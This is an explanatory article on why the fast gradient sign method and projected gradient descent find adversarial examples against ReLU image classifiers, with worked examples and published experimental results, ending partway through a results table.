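# Why the fast gradient sign method works on ReLU networks, and when it fails

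## What are the fast gradient sign method and a ReLU network?

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is a way of making a neural network misclassify an input by changing the input very slightly. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input once, keeps only the sign of each entry, and moves every input value by the same small amount in the direction of its sign. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced the method in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* and attributed its success to the near-linear behaviour of modern networks. ReLU networks, the most common kind, seem to fit this explanation because they compute functions made of linear pieces. On a linear function, the signed step produces the largest increase possible when each input value can change by at most that amount. However, a step on a ReLU network can cross from one linear piece into another.

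### Classifiers, losses and gradients

A classifier takes an input x, such as an image represented as a list of pixel values, and assigns it to one of several classes. The last layer of the network produces one score per class, called a logit, and the predicted class is the one with the largest logit. The margin is the correct class's logit minus the largest other logit, so the prediction is wrong when the margin is negative.

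The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The cross-entropy loss, J, is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct class. In this example it is 0.41 if the first class is correct and 2.41 if the third is. *DL101 Neural Network Outputs and Loss Functions* (Berzal, 2025) points out that the logarithm penalizes confident mistakes heavily.

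Training computes the derivatives of this loss with respect to the network's weights, θ, and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. FGSM holds the weights fixed and computes the derivatives with respect to the input instead. This input gradient, ∇ₓJ, has one entry per pixel value, and a positive entry means a slight increase in that value raises the loss. Computing it requires access to the network's internals, a situation that the US standards agency NIST (2025) calls white-box.

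### The attack and its repeated form

The formula is

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

where x is the original input, y its correct label and x′ the altered input. The sign function returns +1 for a positive entry, −1 for a negative one and 0 for zero, so a pixel value with a tiny derivative moves exactly as far as one with a huge derivative. The number ε is the perturbation budget, the most that any single input value may change. Since each value can vary within its own limits whatever the others do, the allowed inputs form a box around x. Mathematicians call this box the ℓ∞ ball, after the norm that measures a vector by its largest absolute entry.

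Unless some derivative is zero, FGSM moves the input to a corner of the box. A CIFAR-10 image (a small colour photograph from a standard ten-class benchmark) has 3,072 values, so its box has 2³⁰⁷² corners, and FGSM computes one of them without testing any others. It does not guarantee that the network will misclassify the result. If the network does, the result is an adversarial example, which is an input changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong.

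The attack takes little computation. A forward pass computes the logits and the loss, and a backward pass (backpropagation) applies the chain rule from the loss back to the input. According to the survey *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015), computing a gradient this way typically takes two to three times as much computation as evaluating the function, and always less than six times, however many inputs there are. Finite differences, the naive alternative, need one evaluation per variable plus one more, as the textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) explains, which comes to 3,073 forward passes for a CIFAR-10 image. *Sparse Weight Activation Training* (2020) reports that the backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, because each layer computes one gradient for its inputs and another for its weights. FGSM needs only the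 input gradients, so by that count it takes about as much computation as classifying two images.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the same step repeated in small moves. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard strong attack. In symbols,

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, xₜ, y)))

where α is a step size, usually well below ε, and Π clips every value back into the box around the original x. (Despite the name, the attack climbs the loss.) What PGD gains over FGSM is a fresh gradient at each new point. An earlier version, the basic iterative method of *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), starts from x itself, while PGD usually starts from a random point in the box. PGD-10 takes ten steps and needs ten forward and backward passes.

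Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reports that a CIFAR-10 network with standard training, which uses only unmodified images, correctly classified 95.01% of clean test images and 0.00% under PGD-20. Robust accuracy depends on both the network and the attack, because a weaker attack misses some adversarial examples and so gives a higher figure.

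Adversarial training replaces or supplements the training images with adversarial examples generated against the current model. Mądry and colleagues formulate it as choosing the weights that minimise the average, over the training data, of the largest loss anywhere in each image's box. An attack is used to approximate that largest loss. Shafahi and colleagues used seven-step PGD to train a network to withstand changes of up to 8 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255, and measured a robust accuracy of 45.84% under PGD-20. Clean accuracy fell to 87.25%, and training took 5,418 minutes, compared with 780 without adversarial examples. FGSM requires only one attack gradient per update, which is much of its appeal for training.

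### What a ReLU network computes

A rectified linear unit (ReLU) computes max(0, t), which leaves positive values unchanged and replaces negative values with zero. Its derivative is 1 for positive t and 0 for negative t. Each layer of a ReLU network multiplies its input by a weight matrix, adds a vector of constants (the biases), and applies a ReLU to every entry of the result, except for the last layer, which has no ReLU. For a given input, each ReLU is either active (positive output) or inactive (zero output). The activation pattern is the list of these states for all the ReLUs in the network.

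With the pattern fixed, nothing nonlinear remains. An active ReLU multiplies its input by 1 and an inactive one multiplies it by 0. A network with two hidden layers therefore reduces to

F(x) = Vx + a, with V = W₃ D₂ W₂ D₁ W₁

Here W₁, W₂ and W₃ are the weight matrices, and a is the combined contribution of the biases. D₁ and D₂ are diagonal matrices with a 1 for each active unit and a 0 for each inactive one, so multiplying by them sets the inactive rows to zero (Behrmann, Dittmer et al., 2018, *Analysis of Invariance and Robustness via Invertibility of ReLU-Networks*). Each row of V is the gradient of one logit. Since V depends on x only through the pattern, the gradient is the same at every input that shares the pattern.

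A set of inputs with the same pattern is called a linear region, although the constant a makes the function affine rather than strictly linear. Definitions vary. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, found six in common use, no two of them equivalent. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, use "linear region" only for pieces bounded by jumps in the gradient and call the sets with a common pattern "activation regions", though they also show that the numbers of the two are usually nearly equal. The definition by pattern is useful for studying an attack because the regions it gives are convex. If the first and last points of a straight step have the same pattern, so does every point between them, so comparing the patterns at those two points shows whether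 the step stayed inside the region.

A small network from Stargalla and colleagues shows how the gradient changes at a boundary. It has two inputs, u and v, two hidden layers of three ReLUs each, no biases and a single output. The rows of W₁ are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1); those of W₂ are (−1, 1, −1), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1); W₃ is (1, −1, 1). Where 0 < u < v, the first two units of each hidden layer are active and the third is not. Multiplying out gives V = (−1, 0), so the output is −u. Across the diagonal, where 0 < v < u, the first unit of the second layer switches off because its input, v − u, is negative. V becomes (0, −1) and the output is −v. The two formulas agree on the diagonal, so the output is continuous, but the gradient jumps.

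The jump in the gradient can make a signed step less effective. At u = 1, v = 1.1, the output is −1 and its gradient is (−1, 0). An attacker who wants to lower the output with a budget of 0.3 therefore raises u to 1.3 and leaves v unchanged. With a constant gradient, the output would fall by 0.3, but it falls by only 0.1 because it depends only on v once u passes 1.1.

Inside one region, the gradient of each logit is constant, but the gradient of the loss J is not, because J passes the logits through the softmax, which is nonlinear. The gradient of J is a weighted sum of the rows of V, and the weights change with the probabilities. With two classes, this only rescales the gradient and leaves every sign the same, but with more classes some signs can flip.

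### From "too nonlinear" to "too linear"

Attacks of this general type are older than deep learning, and NIST traces work on fooling linear spam filters to 2004. For deep networks, the starting point is *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which introduced the term "adversarial example". (NIST credits Biggio and colleagues with independently discovering gradient-based attacks in the same year.) Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change to an image that would make a network assign it a chosen wrong label. They used L-BFGS, an iterative optimiser, to minimise a weighted sum of the size of the change and the loss for the wrong label, and searched over the weighting to find a misclassified image close to the original. The method worked on every sample they tried, on all the networks they studied, but it was slow, which *Adversarial Attacks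 and Defences Competition* (2018) lists among its main drawbacks.

It was unclear why the examples existed. Szegedy and colleagues described a network's output as a "highly nonlinear function" of its input and the adversarial examples as low-probability "pockets". They guessed that the pockets might be extremely rare yet lie close to almost every input, much as the rational numbers lie among the reals, but said they had no deep understanding of the matter. Extreme nonlinearity became a commonly suspected cause. However, it fits badly with one of their own results, in which a linear classifier was about as easy to fool as deeper networks. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they measured the average distortion needed to bring accuracy on the training images to zero. It was 0.058 and 0.065 for two networks with two hidden layers, and 0.062 for a lightly regularised linear classifier with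 no hidden layers.

Goodfellow and colleagues instead attributed adversarial examples to linearity. A linear model's score is a sum of inputs times weights. Moving each of n inputs by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by ε·m·n, where m is the average absolute weight. No input changes by more than ε, but the total effect grows with the number of inputs, so a linear model with enough inputs will have adversarial examples. They argued that deep networks are close enough to linear to have the same weakness. Designers chose ReLUs and maxout units (which output the largest of several linear functions) because near-linear networks are easier to train. If they were right, a perturbation computed for a linear approximation of a network should also cause errors in the network itself. FGSM computes this perturbation, and they took its success as evidence for their explanation.

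"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" also cites transfer between networks as evidence for its linear explanation. Networks trained separately, even on different data, often misclassify the same adversarial examples. This would be expected if they had all learned roughly the same linear classifier, because they would then be vulnerable to perturbations in the same directions. If adversarial examples instead lay in scattered pockets of very irregular functions, there would be no reason for the pockets to coincide across networks.

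The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) can work on a network that is fairly far from linear, so its success doesn't show that the network is linear. As Goodfellow and colleagues themselves observe, a perturbation only needs to be large enough and have a positive dot product with the gradient.

### Two claims about linearity

The linear explanation can mean two things, and they need separate evidence.

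The strong claim is that the step stays in one linear region, so the activation pattern is the same at x′ as at x and each logit changes at a constant rate along the step. Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2018), in *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions*, show how to compute the distance over which this is guaranteed. For each hidden unit, they divide the absolute value of the number entering its ReLU by the sum of the absolute values of that number's derivatives with respect to the network's input. The smallest quotient is the ℓ∞ distance from x to the edge of its region, and if ε is smaller than this, the whole box lies inside the region. This condition is demanding because a single hidden unit close to its switching point is enough to break it.

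The weak claim is that the gradient changes little along the step, however many boundaries the step crosses. Writing δ for the step, the change in loss is

J(x + δ) − J(x) = ∫₀¹ δ · ∇ₓJ(x + tδ) dt

which is the step multiplied by the average gradient along the way. FGSM knows only the gradient at t = 0, and it does well when that gradient resembles the average. When the gradient changes little throughout the box, the network has local linearity there. In the six-unit example one switch replaced the gradient entirely. In a wide network a single ReLU may account for a very small part of V, so that one crossing hardly matters, and the effects of many crossings may either accumulate or largely cancel. Counting the boundaries that a step crosses can therefore refute the strong claim without deciding the weak one.

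## When is one signed gradient step the strongest possible attack?

The signed step is the strongest possible attack on a linear score, and also on a two-class ReLU network when the whole box around the input lies in one linear region. If the box extends beyond that region or there is a third class, the step can miss adversarial examples, even when the network has only two inputs.

### The best step on a linear score

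Suppose a score is w·x + b and an attacker wants to raise it by adding a change δ, with no entry of δ larger than ε in absolute value. The score changes by

w·δ = w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … + wₙδₙ

Each term involves only its own entry of δ, and the limit on one entry does not depend on the others, so the attacker can maximise the terms one at a time. The largest possible value of wᵢδᵢ is ε|wᵢ|, at δᵢ = ε·sign(wᵢ). Adding up the terms gives a total gain of

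ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = ε‖w‖₁

where ‖w‖₁, the ℓ1 norm, is the sum of the absolute weights. No other change in the box does better. With w = (2, −1, 0.5) and ε = 0.1, for example, the best change is (0.1, −0.1, 0.1), and it raises the score by 0.35.

The proof also shows why FGSM can discard the sizes of the gradient's entries without weakening the attack. The sign of a weight determines which way to move that input, and the size determines only how much the move adds to the attack's effect. Getting one sign wrong reduces that effect by 2ε|wᵢ|, which is small if the weight is small.

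For a general loss, the lecture notes *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018) describe FGSM as choosing the change in the box that has the largest dot product with the gradient. FGSM therefore solves a linear approximation of the attacker's problem exactly. Any shortfall from the strongest attack comes from the difference between this approximation and the real loss.

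### Many inputs, and the contrast with random noise

For n inputs with an average absolute weight of m, the gain ε‖w‖₁ equals the ε·m·n of the linear explanation. Random noise of the same size typically changes the score far less. If each input moves by +ε or −ε with equal probability, independently of the others, the expected change in the score is zero and its standard deviation is ε‖w‖₂, where ‖w‖₂ is the square root of the sum of squared weights. When all the weights have the same size m, the standard deviation is ε·m·√n. The signed step then changes the score √n times as much as typical noise, a factor of 28 for an MNIST image with 784 pixels and about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image.

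Unequal weights reduce the signed step's advantage over random noise. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proved that a linear classifier tolerates about √n times as much random noise as worst-case change, with both measured by Euclidean length. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) extended the comparison to other shapes, including the box, in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓₚ and Gaussian noise*. For the box, the factor is ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂, up to constants. It is 1 if the classifier uses a single input, since noise on the other inputs has no effect, and about 0.8√n if the weights point in a random direction.

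The gain need not grow in proportion to n, because m may shrink as n grows, as Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues pointed out in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018). Standard initialisation gives each weight a variance of about 1/n, to keep signals the same size from layer to layer, so m falls like 1/√n and the gain grows like ε√n. They proved this growth rate for common architectures at initialisation and found in experiments that it persisted after training, though strong regularisation weakened it.

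Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, object to the whole dimension argument. They argue that if the distributions of weights and pixel values stay the same, the clean score w·x also grows in proportion to n, so the attack gains nothing relative to the score it has to overturn. To test this, they enlarged MNIST images of 3s and 7s from 28×28 to 200×200 pixels by interpolation and trained a linear classifier at each size. Making the classifier mislabel 99% of the test digits took a change of Euclidean length 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. The root-mean-square change per pixel was about 0.16 in both cases, even though the large images have 51 times as many pixels.

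The two results are compatible because adding inputs affects the clean score differently in each setting. Interpolation adds near-copies of existing pixels, so the clean score and the attack's gain grow together. With random weights, the terms of w·x have mixed signs and partly cancel, so the clean score stays about the same size as n grows. The terms of the signed step all have the same sign, so the attack's gain keeps growing. More inputs therefore help an attacker when they add this kind of cancellation to the clean score, which interpolation does not do.

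### Two classes: from logistic regression to a linear region

An attacker usually wants to raise a loss, and the loss is not linear even when the score is. With two classes this makes no difference. Writing M for the margin, the cross-entropy loss is

J = ln(1 + e^(−M))

which rises whenever M falls. The change that lowers the margin most is therefore also the one that raises the loss most. The gradient of J is a negative multiple of the gradient of M, so FGSM moves every input in the direction that lowers the margin.

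Logistic regression is a two-class classifier whose margin is linear in the input, so FGSM is exact for it. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell MNIST 3s from 7s, with pixel values between 0 and 1. Its error rate was 1.6% on the original images and 99% on FGSM images at ε = 0.25. No other change in the box could raise the error rate above 99%, because none lowers any image's margin more than FGSM does. The attack adds one fixed pattern of +0.25s and −0.25s to every 3 and subtracts the same pattern from every 7.

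The argument carries over to a two-class ReLU network if the whole box lies in one linear region. The margin is then affine throughout the box, M(x + δ) = M(x) + g·δ with a constant gradient g, and its lowest value is

M(x) − ε‖g‖₁

FGSM reaches this value. If the model still classifies the perturbed input correctly, the box contains no adversarial examples, so a failed attack proves that the model is robust on that input.

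FGSM can miss the strongest attack even when its step stays inside the input's linear region. Consider a network with one input and the margin M(x) = 0.5 − 0.1x − 5·ReLU(−x − 0.1), attacked at x = 0 with ε = 0.5. The slope at 0 is −0.1, so FGSM moves right to 0.5, crosses no boundary and lowers the margin to 0.45, which matches the linear estimate. Moving left to −0.5 would have lowered the margin to −1.45, because the ReLU switches on at −0.1 and the margin then drops steeply, but this drop can't be detected from the gradient at 0.

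### What Dou, Osher and Wang prove

*Mathematical Analysis of Adversarial Attacks* (Dou, Osher and Wang, 2018) analyses FGSM on ReLU networks with any number of classes. It proves that the step does not decrease the loss. This does not guarantee that the predicted class changes or that the step is the best one available, so the theorems are weaker than the abstract's claim that the attack can fool any convolutional ReLU network "within a specific regime".

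For a network with a single linear layer followed by a softmax, the result holds for every ε. Cross-entropy is a convex function of the logits, which are linear in the input, so the loss is also convex in the input. A convex function never falls below its tangent, so a signed gradient step of size ε raises the loss by at least ε‖∇ₓJ‖₁, the increase that the linear approximation gives.

Adding a hidden ReLU layer brings in a condition on ε. If W is the first weight matrix, and no entry of Wx is zero, their theorem requires

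ε < |Wx|min / ‖W‖∞

where |Wx|min is the smallest absolute value entering any ReLU, and ‖W‖∞ is the largest sum of absolute weights in any row of W. Changing every input by at most ε changes each entry of Wx by at most ε‖W‖∞, so under this condition no ReLU can switch. The network then behaves as a single linear layer for the length of the attack, and the earlier proof applies.

For deeper networks, the theorem assumes that ε is too small to switch any ReLU on or off, so it applies only where the network is linear over all allowed perturbations. This limit on ε doesn't depend on whether a person could see the change.

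Dou and colleagues also print an explicit bound on ε for deep networks, but it is too large. It divides the values entering each layer's ReLUs by the norm of that layer's weights alone, ignoring how much the earlier layers may have amplified a change to the input. Suppose the first layer multiplies each of two inputs by 10, and a unit in the second layer subtracts the second result from the first. At the input (1, 0.9), the values entering the first layer's ReLUs are 10 and 9, and the second-layer unit receives 10 − 9 = 1. The printed bound allows any ε below 0.5, but lowering the first input by 0.05 and raising the second by 0.05 brings the unit to its switching point. A safe bound divides by the product of the norms of all the layers up to and including the current one, which gives 1/(10 × 2) = 0.05 here.

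### Overshooting a kink

Consider a two-class network with two inputs, two hidden ReLUs and the margin

M = 0.5 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + 3·ReLU(x₁ − 0.3)

At the input (0.1, 0.1), the first ReLU is active and the second is not. The margin is 0.3, so the prediction is correct, and the margin's gradient is (−1, −1). FGSM therefore raises both inputs by ε, whatever ε is.

With ε = 0.1, both inputs can range from 0 to 0.2. This box touches the line x₁ + x₂ = 0 only at one corner and does not reach the kink at x₁ = 0.3. FGSM moves to (0.2, 0.2), where the margin is 0.1. That is the minimum over the box, so the attack fails only because the box contains no adversarial example.

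With ε = 0.2, the lower-left corner of the box crosses the line x₁ + x₂ = 0, so the guarantee no longer applies. FGSM still finds the strongest attack in the box, (0.3, 0.3), which the network misclassifies with a margin of −0.1.

With ε = 0.5, FGSM moves to (0.6, 0.6). The linear approximation gives a margin of −0.7 there, but the second ReLU has switched on and adds 3 × 0.3 = 0.9, so the actual margin is +0.2 and the network classifies the input correctly again. The box still contains adversarial examples. Its lowest margin is −0.4, at (0.3, 0.6), where x₂ has moved as far as it can and x₁ has stopped at the kink. One signed step cannot reach this point because it moves both inputs by the same amount.

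Smaller steps can reach it, because each one uses a new gradient. Beyond the kink, the margin's gradient is (2, −1), so the attack pushes x₁ back down while x₂ keeps rising. The table follows a repeated attack with steps of 0.1, clipped to the same box. The attack takes the derivative of a ReLU at exactly zero to be 0, the usual convention.

| Steps taken | x₁ | x₂ | Margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
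| 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.5 | −0.3 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| 6 | 0.3 | 0.6 | −0.4 |

Further steps alternate between the last two points, and the network misclassifies both.

In this example, FGSM succeeds when ε is between 0.15 and 0.3 and fails above that. A perfect attack never gets worse as ε grows, because the larger box contains the smaller one. An attacker who suspects overshooting can therefore keep the original gradient and try shorter steps along the same line. A step of length 0.2 finds the adversarial example at (0.3, 0.3), though not the stronger one at (0.3, 0.6).

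Trained networks behave similarly. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) describes networks that, after training on FGSM examples, appear robust to a full-size perturbation but fail at a smaller one. Step size also matters in attacks that take several steps. Dou and colleagues used ten signed steps to try to make a 56-layer network classify CIFAR-10 cats as dogs. The success rate rose with step size up to 0.015, then fell.

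Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, compared FGSM with its repeated form on four networks with standard training, using ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. FGSM fooled Inception-v3 on 72.3% of images, and the repeated attack fooled it on 100%. For Inception-ResNet-v2, the figures were 55.3% and 99.6%. Dong and colleagues point out that the assumption of linearity may fail when the distortion is large. The success rates alone can't confirm that overshooting caused the gap, because a repeated attack also benefits when the gradient changes direction for other reasons.

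Short steps avoid much of the problem. *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko, 2026) uses FGSM to estimate how far inputs lie from a network's decision boundary, but only at relatively short distances. The paper also reports a failure unrelated to step length. After long training, inputs far from the boundary often had gradients so small that the computer rounded them to zero. The sign of zero is zero, so FGSM does not move these inputs, even if the exact gradient would have given the right direction.

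### Three or more classes

With more than two classes, FGSM can fail even if every logit is linear across the whole box. The loss combines all the rival classes, and a step that raises each rival's logit a little relative to the true class may be a much weaker attack than one that raises a single rival's logit a lot.

Suppose there are two inputs and two rival classes, each with a logit 1 below the correct one. Let d₁ and d₂ be the rivals' logits minus the correct class's logit, so both start at −1, and let their gradients be (3, −2) and (−2, 3). The gradient of the loss is

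∇ₓJ = p₁(3, −2) + p₂(−2, 3)

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the rival classes. They are equal here, so the gradient points along (1, 1), and FGSM raises both inputs. At ε = 0.3, each rival gains 3 × 0.3 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.3. Both still trail by 0.7, and the prediction does not change.

A step aimed only at the first rival raises the first input and lowers the second. That rival gains 3 × 0.3 + 2 × 0.3 = 1.5 and overtakes the correct class by 0.5. The other rival falls further behind, but the attack needs only one rival to outscore the correct class. This step succeeds at any ε above 0.2, whereas FGSM needs ε above 1.

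At ε = 0.3, the aimed step also does better when measured by the loss. It raises the loss from 0.55 to 1.00, while FGSM raises it to 0.69. For budgets below about 0.08, FGSM raises the loss more. This agrees with a lemma in *Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss* (2018), which shows that on a smooth loss the signed step falls short of the best attack by an amount of order ε². This shortfall becomes negligible as ε shrinks, but the lemma does not determine how small ε has to be for a particular network.

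Taking smaller steps does not help here if the attack starts from the original input. The two rivals remain equally probable along the diagonal, so each new gradient points along (1, 1). A random starting point can break the tie. If one rival becomes more than 1.5 times as probable as the other, the two gradient entries have different signs and the attack moves toward the correct corner. With small steps and a uniformly random start in the box, this happens about three times in four.

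*An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) addresses this problem by targeting each incorrect class in turn. With linear logits, the difference between an incorrect class's logit and the correct class's logit is also linear, so a signed step maximises it exactly. Trying every incorrect class and keeping the best result therefore finds the lowest margin in the box. For ten classes, this takes nine gradients instead of one.

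Gowal and colleagues also measured how often ordinary PGD fails on linear classifiers. In a million trials with random three-class classifiers that had an adversarial example within the allowed perturbation, PGD with two random starts found one 96.16% of the time. It always succeeded when both wrong classes were reachable, but only 92.39% of the time when just one was. They note that good classifiers typically have few reachable wrong classes, so this weakness matters most for the networks that are hardest to attack.

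In practice, the gap between FGSM and the strongest attack may be small. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that one change usually cannot line up with every class's weights at once, yet FGSM at ε = 0.25 gave a ten-class linear classifier an error rate of 99.9% on MNIST. With a budget that large, a step much weaker than the best one can still cause an error. The gap also narrows when one rival class is much more probable than the others, because it dominates the gradient.

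### Pixel limits and other norms

Pixel values have to stay in a valid range, usually 0 to 1, so an attack normally clips its result. On a linear score, clipping reduces the gain, but the signed step is still optimal. This is because the allowed values for each pixel still form an interval that does not depend on the other pixels, and the best choice is the end of that interval in the direction of the sign. For example, a black pixel that the step would darken stays black and adds nothing to the gain. Clipping can reduce the gain considerably on MNIST, where most pixels are close to 0 or 1.

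The sign is the right step only because the allowed changes form a box. If the budget limits some other measure of the change, moving one input uses up part of the allowance for the rest, and the attacker has to spend it where it is worth most. *Multiple Perturbation Attack* (2022) lists the best steps for a linear function with gradient g:

- When the largest single change is limited to ε (ℓ∞), the step is ε·sign(g) and the gain is ε‖g‖₁.
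- When the Euclidean length is limited to ε (ℓ2), the step is εg/‖g‖₂ and the gain is ε‖g‖₂.
- When the sum of absolute changes is limited to ε (ℓ1), the whole budget goes on the input with the largest gradient entry, and the gain is ε times the size of that entry.

*Norm-Constrained Flows and Sign-Based Optimization* (2025) shows that if several gradient entries tie for largest in the ℓ1 case, any split of the budget among them is equally good. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues express all three gains as ε times the "dual norm" of the gradient, which is the largest dot product the gradient can have with any change of size 1.

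With g = (12, 5), the three gains are 17ε, 13ε and 12ε. A signed step shrunk to Euclidean length ε would gain about 12ε, compared with 13ε for the proper ℓ2 step. The shortfall is much greater when a few inputs matter far more than the rest. If one of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values had a large derivative and the others had negligible but non-zero ones, the shrunken signed step would change every value by the same amount and achieve about one fifty-fifth of the possible gain.

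## How linear are ReLU networks over the length of an attack?

On trained ReLU networks, an FGSM step usually crosses many linear regions, so the strong claim fails. The evidence on the weak claim is mixed. The gradient at the original image usually predicts whether a score will rise or fall, but it often overestimates the size of the change. The error depends on the network and the step length.

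### The original attack results

Goodfellow and colleagues tested FGSM on maxout networks, which are piecewise linear like ReLU networks. On MNIST with ε = 0.25, the attack fooled a maxout network on 89.4% of test images, and the network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6%. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.1, it fooled a convolutional maxout network on 87.15% of images, and the network assigned an average probability of 96.6% to the wrong labels. The pixel values had a standard deviation of about 0.5 after preprocessing, so ε was about a fifth of a standard deviation.

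These error rates show that the loss usually rose enough to change the prediction, but not whether it rose at the rate the gradient predicted. One plot in the same paper comes closer to testing linearity. It traces the ten logits of a maxout network as ε varies for a single image of a 4. The curves are conspicuously piecewise linear, and the same wrong classes win over wide ranges of ε. However, a maxout network's logits are piecewise linear along any straight line in input space, whatever its weights, so the plot is informative only because the pieces are long enough to see. Even then, many small bends could be invisible at that scale.

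For contrast, Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a radial-basis network, whose confidence in a class decays with distance from a learned centre. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, its error rate was 55.4%, but its average confidence in its mistakes was only 1.2%, compared with an average confidence of 60.6% on clean test images. They took this as a sign that more nonlinear models resist the attack. The error rate is partly evidence against that, because a step derived from a linear approximation still made a very nonlinear model misclassify more than half the images. The low confidence follows from the decay with distance. The network also never gave any class a probability above 0.5 on 10,000 images of random noise.

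Two experiments suggest that the gradient reflects structure coarser than a single linear region. In the first, Goodfellow and colleagues trained twelve maxout networks with different random seeds and combined their predictions. An attack computed on the whole ensemble fooled it on 91.1% of images, and an attack computed on one member fooled the ensemble on 87.9%. Separately trained networks have different region boundaries, so a direction that works on all of them can't depend on the details of one network's regions.

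The second experiment tested a linear softmax classifier and the radial-basis network on a maxout network's adversarial examples. When the linear classifier and the maxout network were both wrong, they chose the same class 84.6% of the time. For the radial-basis network and the maxout network, the figure was 54.3%. The higher figure fits the idea that the maxout network behaves much like a linear classifier. But some agreement would occur anyway, since all three models learned from the same digits and some digits look alike. Even the radial-basis network agreed far more often than the one time in nine expected if it picked a wrong class at random.

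### A linear classifier with no adversarial examples

Tanay and Griffin object that linearity is not enough to produce adversarial examples. They built two classes of 100×100 images. The left half of every image is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. They trained a linear support vector machine on 5,000 images of each class, and it separated them perfectly. Its weights were close to zero on the left half and close to one on the right.

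To change this classifier's prediction, an attacker has to shift the right half by about 0.5 per pixel, which turns it grey. A person would also see the result as halfway between the classes, so it isn't an adversarial example. FGSM finds the best perturbation within the budget here, so it fails at budgets below about 0.5 only because no perturbation that small works. Having 10,000 inputs doesn't help the attacker, because they increase the clean score as well as the effect of the perturbation.

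Tanay and Griffin also argue that the MNIST results are a poor guide to deep networks. The change that fools a linear classifier on MNIST is easy to see and resembles the average 3 minus the average 7. In Goodfellow and colleagues' best-known example, the ImageNet network GoogLeNet misclassified a photograph after its pixel values changed by only one step on the 0 to 255 scale, in a pattern that looks like noise. The MNIST budget of 0.25 is about 64 steps on the same scale.

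Their alternative explanation is "boundary tilting". Real images lie roughly on a thin surface within the space of all possible images. A decision boundary can separate the classes well along this surface yet tilt so far that it passes close to the images in directions in which the data hardly vary. For linear classifiers, they measured the tilt as the angle between the classifier's weights and those of a classifier that picks the class with the nearer average image. Weaker regularisation allowed more tilt and produced stronger adversarial examples.

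This is an objection to the claim that adversarial examples exist because networks are linear, but linearity could still explain why FGSM finds them. A tilted boundary may be flat or curved, and if the network is close to linear between an image and a nearby boundary, one signed step can cross it. Whether networks are that close to linear has to be measured.

### Finding every boundary on a line

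*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) directly measured how linear ReLU networks are over the length of an attack. Its algorithm, ExactLine, finds every point where a straight line between two inputs crosses from one linear region to another.

The algorithm works through the network layer by layer. Multiplying by a weight matrix and adding biases turns a straight segment into another straight segment, so this part of a layer adds no boundaries. At the ReLUs, each unit's input changes at a constant rate along the segment. If it starts at q and ends at r, it reaches zero at the fraction

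−q / (r − q)

of the way along. ExactLine keeps the fractions between 0 and 1, sorts them, and cuts the segment at those points. Each piece is still straight when it leaves the layer, so the algorithm can treat it as a new segment at the next layer. Affine maps preserve fractions along a line, which lets the algorithm convert every cut back into a position between the two original inputs.

In the six-unit network from the introduction, the attack moved the input from (1, 1.1) to (1.3, 1.1). No first-layer unit changes state on the way. In the second layer, the first unit's input, v − u, falls from 0.1 to −0.2 and crosses zero a third of the way along, at u = 1.1. The line therefore has two pieces, and the network is linear on each.

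In the worst case, the number of pieces grows like dˡ for l layers of d ReLUs each. In practice most units never switch along the line, and ExactLine took seconds on networks with more than 60,000 units. Sotoudeh and Thakur report in their supplement that it took over an hour on large ImageNet networks, mainly because of their max-pooling layers.

They applied ExactLine to lines between MNIST or CIFAR-10 images and the FGSM versions that a network misclassified. For each line, they divided the number of linear pieces by the line's length and compared this density with the density along a random change of the same size. In one example, FGSM made a network classify a CIFAR-10 bird as a cat, and the line had about 213 pieces per unit of distance, compared with about 129 for a random line from the same image. The table gives the ratio of the two densities for networks with standard training,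 with PGD adversarial training, and with DiffAI, which trains with computed bounds on a network's outputs over a whole set of inputs.

| Dataset | Training | Median ratio, FGSM to random | Middle half of the ratios |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | Standard | 1.36 | 0.99 to 1.76 |
| MNIST | PGD | 1.22 | 0.97 to 1.51 |
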